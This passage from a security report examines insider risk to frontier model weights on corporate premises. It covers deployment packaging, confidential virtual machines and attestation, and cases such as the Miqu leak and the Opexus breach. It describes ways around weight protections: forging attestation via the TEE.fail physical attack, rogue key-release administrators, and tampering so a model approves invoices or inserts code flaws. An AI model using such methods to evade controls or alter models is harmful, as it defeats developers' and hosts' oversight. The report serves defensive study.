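# Insider risk when frontier AI models run on corporate premises without security-cleared staff

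## Who runs the machine when a company installs a frontier model in its own data centre?

A large language model consists of a fairly short program and a very large set of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts these numbers and accounts for most of the cost. The trained weights are stored in files. Anyone with a readable copy and enough graphics processors can run the model without the company that trained it, retrain it to remove its safeguards, or pass the copy on, and the developer cannot recall it.

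Most customers have no access to a model's weights and send their questions over the internet to the developer's data centre. Some organisations keep patient records, trading data or factory designs on site because of the law, a regulator or their own caution. For them, several developers offer on-premises deployment, in which the model runs on hardware in the customer's own facility or one the customer has chosen. Developers now offer this even for frontier models, which are near the limit of what AI can currently do. The organisation whose facility houses the model is the host. A developer may guard the weights very carefully in its own data centre, but it relies on system administrators it did not hire and does not supervise to protect the host's copy.

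Some on-premises systems keep an outside connection, which the developer can use to update and manage the software remotely. Others are air-gapped, with no connection to the internet or to the developer's network. According to *Fully air-gapped*, Google Cloud's beginner's guide to its own air-gapped platform, that platform can stay isolated for its whole life.

Engineers who can log in remotely can take over part of the administration, but if the system is air-gapped, someone on the inside has to do all of it. The software also has to be carried in by hand. Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* lists, among the things to prepare, an external hard drive or thumb drive to transfer the downloaded files and a checksum (a short fingerprint of a file) to confirm that they arrived intact.

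### Clearances and ordinary screening

A security clearance is a government's decision, after an investigation, that a person may have access to classified information. In the United States, the candidate fills in a long questionnaire about past homes, jobs, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and criminal history. Investigators check the answers against records and, for the higher levels, interview people who know the candidate. The government keeps checking for new arrests or money trouble after it grants the clearance, and it can withdraw the clearance.

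A private employer usually screens applicants by confirming their identity and right to work, contacting former employers and ordering a criminal-record check, sometimes with a credit check for jobs that involve money. It often hires a specialist firm to run these checks, then decides for itself whether to hire the applicant. Many employers screen people only once, when they hire them.

A company cannot simply buy security clearances for its staff. Governments investigate people who need access to classified information, normally at the request of an agency or an approved contractor. A bank that installs a model to search its loan files isn't handling classified information by doing so, so it has no grounds to request clearances. A few of its administrators may hold clearances from earlier military or contracting work. The rest will have passed whatever screening the bank or its IT contractor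 thought suitable for the job.

### What the developers supply

Google's offer has the fullest public documentation. Google Distributed Cloud reproduces much of Google's cloud in someone else's building. Gemini, Google's main family of models, became generally available on the air-gapped version in August 2025 and entered preview on the connected version the same day, according to SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025). Three of the five early adopters were Singaporean government bodies, and the other two were companies, Liquid C2 and the Japanese telecoms operator KDDI.

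*Google adds AI & partner tools to air-gapped cloud* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the current model on the air-gapped version is Gemini 3.5 Flash, which has been generally available there since October 2026. Flash is the faster, cheaper line of Gemini models, so hosts do not necessarily get Google's most capable model. It is still a closed model that Google sells as frontier AI, and Google says it is among the first large cloud providers to put such a model behind an air gap.

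For the air-gapped version, Google decides which hardware is used. It surveys the site for space, power and cooling, designs the system and sends a plan to a hardware vendor, which ships finished racks to the customer. Customers cannot install the software on machines they already own, and a production system needs at least four racks, according to Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped frequently asked questions*.

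*New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026) describes the connected form as software that Google manages on the customer's own hardware. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API*, the customer buys, installs and maintains servers of a type that Google has certified, while Google deploys and manages the software. The model runs inside confidential virtual machines, whose memory the processor encrypts so that the host's administrators cannot read it by normal means. The customer's staff therefore have physical access to the servers, and Google's staff control the software.

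In April 2026, the latest Gemini Flash models were still in preview on the connected version of Google Distributed Cloud, but companies had already begun using the wider platform. Sambi quotes the chief executive of Samsung SDS, an IT services company, on using Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud for predictive maintenance and quality control in manufacturing.

Price gives some idea of who the hosts might be. Google's FAQ, written when the company had signed only one operating partner, put an air-gapped evaluation system at $300,000 a month and up. Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud* lists the connected platform from $35 per virtual processor a month with a minimum of 96 per site, or about $3,400 a month before the customer buys any servers. Gemini also needs expensive graphics hardware and a licence for each server, so the real bill is much higher. Even so, companies without a large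 security department can afford the connected platform.

Cohere, a Canadian developer that sells mainly to businesses, leaves much more to the customer. After signing, the customer gets a licence key and a list of containers, which are software packages that include everything they need to run. The key lets the customer download and start the containers, according to Cohere's *Private Deployment*. The models include Command, which writes text; Embed, which turns text into numbers that a search engine can compare; and Rerank, which sorts search results.

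The containers hold the models, the software that serves them, and a framework for fine-tuning, or further training, on the customer's own data. According to Cohere's *Private Deployment Overview*, the customer manages the infrastructure with Cohere's guidance, either on its own hardware or in a private section of a commercial cloud, and can cut the model off from outside networks altogether. Setup typically takes less than a day. Cohere promises in *Private deployments* that it has "zero access to the data you process". Customers buy the product partly for that promise, but a developer with no access to the system also won't see much of what the administrators do there.

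Mistral, a French developer, publishes the weights of many of its models and sells licences that let customers run others themselves. It released Mistral Medium 3 in May 2025 without public weights, but offered it to customers to run on their own servers with at least four graphics processors. OpenAI and Anthropic built their businesses on closed models that customers use through the developer's cloud or that of a partner such as Microsoft or Amazon. Since August 2025, OpenAI has also published some open-weight models, which companies can run wherever they like.

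### Closed weights and open weights

The harm from stealing a model's weights depends first on whether they were secret. Google keeps Gemini's weights closed but publishes those of Gemma, a separate family, and released Gemma 4 under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence (최, 2026, *AWS, 유럽 소버린 클라우드에 구글 '젬마4' 정식 제공*). Google Distributed Cloud can run Gemma and Mistral's open models alongside Gemini, so one machine room may hold both public and secret weights. Cohere has published the weights of several Command models, including Command R and Command A, under licences that forbid commercial use. Companies pay Cohere for the right to use these models commercially, but an administrator who copies the standard version gets little that they could not have downloaded.

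If the base model is already published, theft hardly matters, but tampering still does. An administrator who can write to the model's files could replace them with an altered version that, for example, approves certain invoices without proper checks or inserts security flaws into the code it writes. The staff who rely on the model might not notice for a long time.

Customised versions are also worth stealing. A hospital that fine-tunes an open model on its own records ends up with weights that exist nowhere else and may reproduce fragments of those records. The hospital would suffer from a leak, so it has its own reasons to choose its administrators with care. A bank that runs Gemini also decides whom to hire, but most of the loss from a leak would fall on Google, which would lose control of a product it spent a great deal to build. The bank would have to explain the leak and might be sued.

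### The administrators

Google Cloud's *Documentation audiences for Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* sorts the people involved with the system into three groups.

Infrastructure operators look after the whole installation. They test the hardware before it goes in, set up the machines, storage and networks, install patches and upgrades, and respond to incidents. They also monitor the security alerts and logs, so some of them are in effect watching their own group.

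Platform administrators take over once the system is running. They create user accounts, decide who can access what, and set network rules and quotas. Google uses the term broadly. Its examples include IT administrators, who maintain the backups; network administrators, who manage outbound traffic; database administrators; security engineers; compliance auditors; and the people who process invoices.

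Application operators build and run the programs that use the platform. They are software developers, data scientists and machine-learning engineers who work within a single project. Some deploy their own models, but they only need to send requests to Gemini to use it.

Infrastructure operators matter most for the safety of the weights because they control the hardware and everything that runs directly on it. Platform administrators come next because they can grant access to other people and manage backups and outbound traffic, through which a file could leave the building. Application operators are the largest group in many companies and usually have the least access. Google warns that every organisation divides the work differently and that several roles may share a task. In a small IT department, the person who patches the servers may well also create user accounts.

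The groups are defined by task, and their members may work for different employers. Google's FAQ lists two possible managers for an air-gapped system, Google or a trusted partner. The beginner's guide, also some years old, adds the customer as a third. In the connected version, Google now does the software half of the infrastructure operator's job and the host does the hardware half. Cohere's customers do both halves. Cohere's private deployments typically run on Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing containers across many servers, and the administrators will often be the people who already run it for the customer's other software.

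### Contractors, resellers and local operators

Many companies pay another firm to run their servers, and Google has built a sales channel around this practice. In 2024, Shirodkar's *Run AI anywhere with Google Distributed Cloud innovations* introduced Managed GDC Providers, which sell Google Distributed Cloud as a service and also design, install and operate it for the buyer. Clarence, T-Systems and World Wide Technology (WWT) were already working as providers.

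WWT was the first company Google approved to operate air-gapped systems in the United States. *Google Public Sector and WWT Team Up to Enhance Cloud Sovereignty* (Niemiec) is mostly about federal agencies, though WWT also serves commercial enterprises. In Luxembourg, Telindus offers companies a disconnected platform that regional providers operate and manage, according to its page *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped*. A firm can become a Managed GDC Provider only by invitation. A June 2025 copy of Google Cloud's product page, also titled *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped*, describes the first step as a check of the firm's technical and business capability, without mentioning its staff.

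Other companies handle different parts of the work. Cirrascale, an American cloud company, delivers Gemini on customers' premises in connected or air-gapped form and handles tuning, scaling and support. *Private AI Just Got a Lot More Powerful* (LaPan, 2026) presents this as the main attraction, since the customer no longer has to set up and maintain the infrastructure. If the customer buys Dell servers, Dell's service staff install them in the customer's data centre and Google then deploys the software, according to Dell's *A Partnership Made for Data Control* (2025).

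Suppose a hospital group buys the connected form this way and has already outsourced its IT. Dell's installers handle the servers first, then the outsourcing firm's administrators look after them, perhaps with a subcontractor on the night shift. A repair technician comes when a part fails. Google has a contract with the hospital group and a partnership with Dell, but it may never learn the name of anyone who has had physical access to the servers. Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud Hosted Service Specific Terms* (February 2024 version) also allow a reseller to take the customer's place, which can put another company between Google and the hospital group.

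Google Cloud Dedicated goes furthest, because it deliberately keeps out Google's own staff. It is a separate copy of Google's cloud that an independent local company runs for many customers, so the local company is the host and the customers are its tenants. Google Cloud states that the local company's staff handle everything from physical security and hardware maintenance to administration and support, and that Google's standard operators have no direct access. The local company also holds the cryptographic keys that the system's security depends on, and itself builds the software from source code. In France the operator is S3NS, whose service has a security qualification from the national cybersecurity agency. A German version is in preview.

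European customers want this arrangement because it protects them from foreign interference, including by Google. Gemini is not yet available this way. *Google 將 Gemini 引進主權雲 斷網仍可獨立運作一年* (葉, 2026) reports that Google announced plans in November 2026 to offer it, but gave no date. The same report describes a local operator that can run the system for up to 12 months without a connection to Google and can refuse Google's updates. If the plan goes ahead, closed weights will sit in a facility where none of the staff work for Google. Google calls these people "vetted local experts", but its product page does not explain what the vetting involves.

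Google lets customers specify who the operators are, at least for the air-gapped version. Gupta and Bonnett (2023) wrote in *Your cloud, your way* that Google, a trusted partner or both together could operate it, and that customers could customise "elements like operator citizenship and clearance requirements". The 2025 copy of the product page has almost the same sentence next to an advertisement for Gemini, and the beginner's guide mentions cleared personnel for hardware support and maintenance. Gupta and Bonnett address banks, hospitals, manufacturers and utilities as well as governments, so in principle a private company can ask for this too.

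But it is an option for satisfying the customer's own regulator or security office, and neither text makes it a condition of receiving Gemini. A manufacturer that wanted cleared operators would also have to find a provider that already employs some, because the manufacturer cannot get clearances for new people. Google's overview contains no such option for the connected form, and the customer maintains the hardware with whatever staff or contractors it has.

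## What can a host's administrator or contractor do to the weights?

An administrator or contractor at the host could harm the developer by copying the weights, altering the model or its safeguards, or keeping a copy after the licence ends. How easily they could do so depends largely on how the developer packages the model.

Copying is the most serious harm for a closed model, because the developer cannot recall a stolen copy. The original keeps working, so the host may not notice the theft. The thief might sell the copy, take it to a new employer or post it online.

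An administrator could change how a model behaves by replacing or retraining its weights, but changing the software around it is simpler. Companies usually run a model inside software that filters questions and answers and adds standing instructions to each request. Someone who controls that software could switch off the filters or rewrite the instructions. The host's own staff and customers would usually suffer first, since they rely on the answers.

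Copies of the weights can accidentally remain on the host's systems after the licence ends. They may be in its software archive, in last month's backups and on a forgotten test server. The host then has little reason to guard them, and the developer may not know they exist.

### The size of the file

The size of a weight file in bytes is the number of weights, or parameters, times the bits used for each, divided by eight. A model with 100 billion parameters takes about 100 GB at 8 bits each and 50 GB at 4 bits. Developers often train at 16 bits and then round the weights to fewer bits to save memory, which makes the model somewhat less accurate. This is called quantisation, and the Mistral model that leaked in 2024 under the name Miqu was a quantised copy.

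Either version of the 100-billion-parameter model fits on a pocket-sized drive. A one-gigabit-per-second network connection could transfer the larger one in about 13 minutes.

The biggest models are larger than this, with hundreds of billions to a few trillion parameters according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic. At 8 bits per parameter, three trillion parameters take up 3 TB, which still fits on a portable drive.

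Google does not publish the size of Gemini Flash, but the hardware sets a rough upper limit. The server Google specifies for the connected product has eight NVIDIA H200 graphics processors with 141 GB of memory each, or about 1.1 TB in all. The weights share that memory with data from users' requests.

Willison (2025), in *Medium is the new large*, gives a minimum of four graphics processors for running Mistral Medium 3. Four 80 GB cards, a common size at the time, hold 320 GB, so the model's weights probably take up no more than that.

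The size of the weights file won't stop a thief. The developer has to keep the unencrypted weights away from the host's staff, which is difficult because a computer needs them to run the model. Methods for computing on encrypted data exist, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judge them too immature for frontier models.

### Ordinary containers on the host's servers

Cohere's private deployments use containers that the customer downloads with a licence key. Cohere tells customers that after the download they can "re-tag and replicate this image anywhere" they want. It allows this because a local copy lets the host's servers start the model without contacting Cohere each time, as an air-gapped system must.

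Mistral's models also run on standard software. Mistral AI's *Self-Deployment* recommends vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models, and NVIDIA's *Build Agents and Understand Long Docs with Mistral Medium 3* offers that model in ready-made containers. Standard software is easier for the host's staff to install, and they may already use the same tools for other models.

A developer can encrypt the files in a container, which protects the weights on a lost disk or stolen backup. But the software has to decrypt the weights before the model can answer a question. On an ordinary server, an administrator with full control of the operating system can read the memory of any running program. Encrypting the files therefore gives little protection against the people who run the server.

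Many people may have this kind of access. Infrastructure operators have it through the servers, and Kubernetes administrators have it through the containers. The people who manage storage, backups and the internal archive of container images can copy the weight files, which is enough to steal the model if the developer has not encrypted them. A contractor who covers for any of them at night needs the same permissions, and a former employee may still have them if nobody has closed the account.

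The licence key does not make this group smaller, because someone with readable weights can load them into other software. The key controls the download, and an expiry date might stop the developer's own software from starting.

Tampering is also hard to spot in this arrangement. Cohere supplies fine-tuning tools with its model, so changing the model may be part of somebody's job. A host can keep a list of checksums for approved files and check the current files against it, but this works only if the people who can change the files can't also change the list.

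Cohere does use stronger protection in another product, Model Vault Encrypted. According to Cohere's *Remote Attestation*, the customer's software checks a signed report from the hardware before it sends any data, and neither Cohere nor the people running the servers can read the requests. This is meant to protect the customer's data, but a developer can use the same technology to protect its weights from the customer.

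### Inside a confidential virtual machine

A virtual machine is a simulated computer that runs on a real one under the control of a program called a hypervisor. Normally, whoever controls the hypervisor can read the virtual machine's memory. A confidential virtual machine prevents this because its memory is encrypted, and the hypervisor and the host's operating system never have the keys.

The protection must also cover the graphics processors, which do most of the computation. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how this works on NVIDIA's hardware. The graphics processor starts in a confidential mode, and the hardware encrypts traffic between it and the main processor and between graphics processors, so the weights stay protected along the whole route.

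Even with encrypted memory, an administrator could start a modified virtual machine that leaks the weights. The developer therefore needs to know what is running before it lets anyone decrypt the model. It can check this through attestation, in which the hardware produces a signed report of the software it has loaded. The signature can be traced to the chip's manufacturer.

NVIDIA, which makes most of the processors that run large models, has published a blueprint for installing closed models on customers' premises in this way. NVIDIA calls theft of the weights by the owner of the infrastructure the biggest risk for a model's developer. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* sets out the steps:

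1. The developer builds and signs the software image for the virtual machine, encrypts the model and writes the rules for releasing the key.
2. The host's staff prepare the server and start the virtual machine from that image.
3. A verification service sends the virtual machine a fresh random number. The processors return a signed report that contains this number along with checksums of the firmware and software. Since the number is new each time, nobody can reuse an old report.
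4. The service compares the report with the approved values. It rejects the report if, for example, someone has changed the image or switched off a security feature.
5. If everything matches, a key server sends the decryption key into the virtual machine over a secure channel, and the software decrypts the model inside the protected memory.

Google's connected product follows the same general idea. Google Cloud's overview describes it for Gemini 2.5 Flash on H200 processors, but Google offers the newer Flash models on NVIDIA's Blackwell processors, so some details may have changed.

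The certified server is a particular Dell model in a fixed configuration. The customer gives Google the server's service tag and other identifying numbers so that Google can identify the machine. The customer also subscribes to an Intel service that certifies processors, and gives Google the access keys to that service. A Google technician then visits the site to install and configure the software.

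While the model is running, the server has to stay connected to the internet so that Google can keep checking it. The attestation service maintains a regular signal between the server and Google, called a heartbeat. If the signal is interrupted for more than 30 consecutive minutes, the confidential virtual machines shut down until it returns. Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* says this is meant to protect both the weights and the customer's prompts while the model is in use.

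This changes all three harms. An administrator who copies the server's memory gets encrypted data. If someone tampers with the software image, the check should fail. If a host keeps the server after its licence ends, the machine stops serving Gemini about half an hour after it loses contact with Google, and Google can presumably cut that contact itself.

### What NVIDIA's design covers

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* also has a table that lists everyone involved in such a deployment, what each controls, and what each should be unable to reach. The version below uses simpler terms.

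| Party | What it controls | What it should not have |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model | Weights, software image, rules for releasing the key | Access to the customer's infrastructure, stored data or operating logs |
| Customer whose data the model processes | Who may use the service, what data goes in, how long to keep it | Readable weights, keys or the model's internals |
| Platform operator | Servers, firmware, storage, networks, starting the virtual machine | Readable weights, keys or decrypted memory |
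| Supplier of the confidential-computing software | Startup and attestation software | Keys to the model, unless it runs the key service |
| Application developer | Handling of prompts, user permissions, the program around the model | Readable weights or keys |
| Key-release authority | Approved values, release rules, key server | Administration of the servers or virtual machine, by default |
| End user | Their own questions and files | The model's internals or administrative control |

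The platform operator, meaning the host's administrator or a contractor who does that job, can usually read everything on a machine that runs ordinary containers. In NVIDIA's design, the operator still starts the virtual machine and can switch off the power, but should not be able to read the weights through any normal administrative tool. Storage, network and support staff should not be able to either.

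The entry for the key-release authority is less reassuring. NVIDIA wants the people who release keys to be separate from those who run the servers, but only "by default". In its standard sequence, the developer loads the keys into a key server on the customer's premises. At a small company, the same administrator might run both the key server and the servers that host the model.

A compromised administrator of attestation or key release would undo much of the protection, and NVIDIA lists this among the dangers that the design does not cover. The administrator could approve a machine or software image that the developer never authorised, without breaking any encryption.

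To keep the host's staff from running the key server, the developer can run it itself or pay an outside firm to do so. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* uses software from Fortanix, a security company that offers it for installation on site and as an online service, which an air-gapped customer can't use.

NVIDIA also excludes side channels, which are indirect traces, such as timing or patterns of memory use, that can reveal a secret. Faults in the software that runs the model could expose the weights as well, because that software handles them in readable form inside the protected memory. Confidential computing takes away administrators' ordinary means of reading memory, but a new side channel or software fault could give them another that doesn't require entering the machine room.

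The program around the model is also outside the protected area. Whoever runs it can change the system prompt, feed the model false documents or alter its answers. Attestation would still report the approved software, because the part it checks is unchanged. A bank worried about tampered loan decisions therefore has to monitor its application developers, even if they can't read the weights.

Developers and hosts also have to trust the companies that make the chips. CENSUS, a Greek security firm, tested Intel and NVIDIA's combined protection on Google's public cloud in *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025). The main attestation steps worked as expected, but the testers could not independently verify some of the firmware. They also pointed out that Intel could technically sign new attestation keys, so a customer should check the reported values itself and not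 just accept Intel's verdict. A contract with the host does not bind the staff of Intel or NVIDIA. The test took place in Google's own data centres, so it does not show whether the protection would stop a dishonest host.

### People who can touch the server

Physical access is the largest gap for on-premises deployment. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) summarises an attack, first disclosed in October 2025, on the confidential-computing features of Intel and AMD server processors. Someone with physical access attaches equipment to the machine and recovers secret keys. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but the researchers built theirs for less than $1,000.

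With those keys, the researchers could forge attestation reports, including on machines whose status was fully up to date. They also passed NVIDIA's check for confidential graphics processors while running the work unprotected. This matters because the developer relies on attestation when deciding whether to release the key to the model weights. The researchers demonstrated the attack on blockchain services and on tools for running AI software, not on Gemini.

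Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that the work applies to its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and to Xeon 6. The server in Google's overview has fifth-generation Xeons. Intel announced no fix, because it considers such physical attacks outside what the technology is meant to stop. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has said it can't repair the memory encryption on current processors with an update.

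In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) discusses two physical attacks from 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, and concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix is unrealistic as of 2026. Until there is one, the security of the weights depends partly on who can get near the machine. A large cloud provider can keep strangers out of its own data centres, but maintenance firms may visit a hospital's or factory's server room every week.

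The attack takes skill and time with the machine, and the researchers also controlled its operating system. A visiting repair technician would normally have only physical access, and a remote administrator would have only the passwords, but in a small IT department one person may well have both.

One proposed remedy is to release secrets only to particular processors in places known to be secure. In Sakurai's version, the organisation that manages a server signs a certificate for the unique number inside the server's processor, and the verifier checks this certificate along with the usual report. The extra check takes a few milliseconds and would stop an outsider from passing off a machine at home as one of the bank's.

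Sakurai would not stop a bank's own technician, because it explicitly excludes attackers who can physically reach the organisation's machines and leaves that problem to the organisation. Physical access is the most important problem for an on-premises model. Google already has the identifying numbers of its customers' servers, but it cannot use them to identify who is physically at the machines.

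The customer has to install the server before Google's technician arrives, so other people have already handled it. The technician can inspect the machine during the visit, but the host looks after it from then on. Attestation checks firmware and software, and the TEE.fail results show that it can't be relied on to detect extra hardware.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite recommendations from RAND, an American research organisation, that the protected hardware used for models with dangerous capabilities should itself resist physical attack. Current server processors do not meet that condition on their own, so they also need locks, cameras and trustworthy staff, all of which the host provides on the customer's premises.

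### When there is no connection to Google

Since Google Cloud's air-gapped version has no outside connection, the 30-minute heartbeat can't work there. Google does not appear to have published an explanation of what replaces it, although its technical manuals for the air-gapped version may contain one. SiliconANGLE reported in 2025 that Google Distributed Cloud supports confidential computing on CPUs and GPUs, but this does not establish who checks the attestation reports or who holds the keys.

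Cirrascale delivers Gemini on customers' premises. In VentureBeat's *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026), Cirrascale's chief executive, Dave Driggers, said that in the company's single-server version, the model exists only in memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. If someone violates the confidential-computing protection, he said, the machine shuts down, records a marker, and then has to go back to Cirrascale, Dell or Google.

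These features would help against someone who unplugs the server and carries it away. Driggers did not explain what counts as a violation or how the machine detects one, so it is hard to know whether the lock would respond to the kind of equipment used in TEE.fail. VentureBeat's broader claim that even physical possession of the hardware gives no access to the weights is too strong, given the attacks of 2025.

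Driggers also described two ways to install a new version of Gemini. The server can connect briefly to Google over a private line, or Cirrascale can take the old server away, erase it and bring another. He did not say how a disconnected server gets its model back after a power cut. One solution is to keep an encrypted copy and a key server on site, as in NVIDIA's blueprint. The model could then restart without outside help, but whoever administers the key server would matter as much to security as anyone who can physically open the server.

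The end of the licence is also harder to enforce on an air-gapped system. Google can presumably stop the connected product by ending the heartbeat, but here somebody has to delete the keys, erase the machine or collect it. A software timer could stop the model on a set date, though Google's public overview does not mention one. Without a timer, Google has to rely on the host or the operating partner to do the work and report it honestly.

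### Whom the contract still has to cover

If the model runs in ordinary containers, the contract has to cover everyone who can administer the servers, Kubernetes, storage, backups or the archive of container images. It also has to cover contractors, their subcontractors and the people who dispose of old drives. At a large company this could mean dozens of people, and the list would change with every new hire or change of supplier. Because the hardware doesn't keep these people from the weights, the developer depends almost entirely on the host's choice of staff and on its internal controls.

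The contract can list fewer people if the model runs in confidential virtual machines that Google checks over the internet. An administrator who only logs in remotely is then a much smaller risk, though still worth covering because of side channels and software faults. The contract should concentrate on people who can open the server or be alone with it, such as installers, repair technicians and data-centre staff. It should cover them from the server's delivery until it is erased, and give special attention to anyone who also has administrator rights.

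An air-gapped system may need the strictest contract terms for people who never touch the server. If the keys or the attestation service are on site, their administrators can release the model to the wrong machine without special equipment. The contract also has to name someone to remove the keys when the licence ends. With either kind of packaging, the contract should cover the application developers who control the model's instructions and answers, since they can change what the model does for the host's users without access to the weights.

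## How often do insiders cause harm, and would background checks have stopped them?

Developers and their customers do not appear to publish counts of thefts from on-premises AI systems, so outsiders cannot tell how often a host's administrators steal weights. The available evidence is one well-documented leak by a customer's employee, several cases of outsourced IT workers who stole or destroyed other things, and some older studies of insiders in general.

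### The Miqu leak

On about 28 January 2024, a user called Miqu Dev posted a language model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. According to VentureBeat, an anonymous user, possibly the same person, posted a link to it on the message board 4chan the same day. The model's 70 billion parameters take up about 35 GB at 4 bits each.

The model's origin was unclear for a few days. Its Hugging Face page listed the same prompt format as Mistral's models. It also performed surprisingly well, coming close to GPT-4, then the leading model, on one benchmark. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reports that in most early tests it equalled or beat Mixtral, the strongest model Mistral had published. Maxime Labonne, a machine-learning scientist at JPMorgan, wondered on LinkedIn whether "miqu" was short for "Mistral quantized".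 Some users suspected that Mistral had leaked the model itself, since it liked to release models unannounced. Others suspected an employee or a customer.

Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then confirmed on X that the model was Mistral's. He blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" but named neither the employee nor the customer. He said the leaked copy was quantised and watermarked, and that the model was an old one Mistral had distributed "quite openly". To offer a few selected customers something quickly, Mistral had retrained Llama 2, whose weights Meta had already published. It finished the main part of the training in September 2023, on the day it released its first public model.

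Mensch left a comment on the Hugging Face page suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution". Mistral did not demand that Hugging Face take the files down, and it does not appear to have sued anyone. Some users objected. One asked for the model's removal in a Hugging Face thread called *Ethical issue(s)*, out of respect for what Mistral had given the open-source community. Others answered that they would upload it again or share it by torrent. Another user had already posted an unquantised version. BarraHome complained in a second thread, also called *Ethical issue(s)*, that this version was stolen too, but closed the thread in less than a day.

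Mistral could be relaxed about the leak because the model was several months old, its starting point was public, and Mensch was already hinting at something better. A developer whose current closed model leaked this way would lose much more, and asking for the files to be removed would probably achieve as little as it would have here.

A background check probably wouldn't have helped. Nothing published suggests that the employee had a criminal record, and from Mensch's description, the employee seems to have wanted to share an exciting model rather than make money, a motive employers don't screen for. The customer would have done better to let fewer people download the files, or to tell those who could that the model was confidential.

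Something similar had happened to Meta in March 2023, when a copy of the first LLaMA model appeared on 4chan about a week after Meta began sharing it with approved researchers. In both cases the public found out because whoever leaked the model wanted other people to use it. A thief who sold a copy privately would have good reason to keep it secret, so these two leaks don't indicate how many secret thefts there have been.

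### Access to Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, a handful of outsiders in a private Discord group were using Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on the day it was announced. The model is unusually good at finding security flaws, and Anthropic had limited it to about 40 companies because it considered a general release too dangerous. According to Bloomberg's account, summarised in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), one member of the group was an Anthropic contractor, and the group combined that person's access with a guess about where the model was located online. They based the guess on details of Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had obtained from Mercor, an AI training company.

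The group reportedly kept using the model, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access when Bloomberg published its story. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through one of its vendors' environments. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, Anthropic had found no evidence that its core systems were affected.

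The group used Mythos but did not obtain its weights, although the word "leaked" appeared in the headline. It could send the model questions only while Anthropic's servers answered them, whereas anyone who downloaded Miqu can still run it.

The case is still useful because the contractor apparently used some legitimate access to reach a model that the access was not meant to cover. None of the reports mentions anything in the contractor's past that an employer could have found. David Lindner, a security executive at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was nearly inevitable because thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access. He was talking about ordinary users, who far outnumber administrators, but the chance that somebody misuses access grows with the number of people in either group.

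### The Akhter brothers at Opexus

Because cases involving model weights are so rare, the best way to test screening is to look at people in similar jobs who misused other kinds of access. The twin brothers Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter were engineers at Opexus, a Washington company that supplies software to more than 45 US federal agencies and hosts data for some of them. Opexus hired them in 2023 and 2024, after both had pleaded guilty in 2015 to conspiring to hack into a government computer, among other crimes. For those crimes, Muneeb was sentenced to three years and three months in prison, and Sohaib to two years.

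Opexus says it did check the brothers' backgrounds. According to CyberScoop's *Opexus claims background checks missed red flags on twins*, the checks went back seven years, which the company called consistent with government and industry standards. A seven-year check in 2023 reaches back only to 2016, so it missed the convictions by about a year. Newspapers had covered the case widely, and a web search for either brother's name could have turned it up.

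Opexus wanted Sohaib to work with the inspector general of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures American bank deposits. The job would have given him access to sensitive financial data, so the FDIC required a stricter background check, for a type of security clearance. FDIC officials eventually discovered the brothers' records through that check and warned Opexus, according to Claims Journal's *Hack of Contractor Was at Root of Massive Federal Data Breach* (2025), a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation.

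On 18 February 2025, Opexus fired the brothers Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter in an online meeting but left their access open. Muneeb began locking and deleting databases during the meeting. More than an hour after he was fired, he copied 1,805 files to a USB drive. The US Department of Justice's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man* reports that the brothers deleted about 96 databases in all and that Sohaib was convicted in May 2026. Muneeb had pleaded guilty to computer fraud and wire fraud the month before, according to the department's *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter*.

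This is the strongest case for screening. A ten-year criminal-record check, which Opexus has since adopted, would have caught both men before they started, and so would a five-minute web search. They were eventually caught by a check that only a government could order, but a private employer could have found everything it turned up.

The Opexus case also shows that a background check can do harm if it comes late. The FDIC's discovery led to the brothers' firing, which led to the deletions. If Opexus had closed their accounts before the meeting, they could have done little afterwards. An administrator at a company hosting a model would need much less time than the brothers had, because copying the weights can take only minutes.

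Closing the accounts would not have prevented all the harm, though. Prosecutors showed at trial that on 1 February, more than two weeks before the firing, Sohaib looked up the password of a person who had filed a discrimination complaint and gave it to his brother. Someone then used it to get into that person's email. Mandiant, the security firm that investigated the breach, had found no malicious activity by the brothers apart from the events around their dismissal.

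Opexus also held a federal security certification that requires contractors to have a personnel screening policy, according to the Senate HELP Committee's *Chair Cassidy Seeks Answers on Opexus Cyber Breach, Calls for More Safeguards*. It had a policy and apparently followed it. A developer that only asks its hosts to screen their administrators could get the same seven-year check. Sohaib told Bloomberg that Opexus had hired him on the understanding that certain clearances would come through, and that it moved him from task to task when they didn't. A host could make the same mistake by letting a new administrator start work before the screening results are in.

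### The bribed support workers at Coinbase

In May 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed that criminals had paid support workers outside the United States to copy its customers' data. The criminals then posed as Coinbase staff and talked customers into handing over their cryptocurrency. They also demanded $20 million from Coinbase, which refused to pay. The theft affected more than 69,000 customers, and Coinbase estimated that it could cost up to $400 million.

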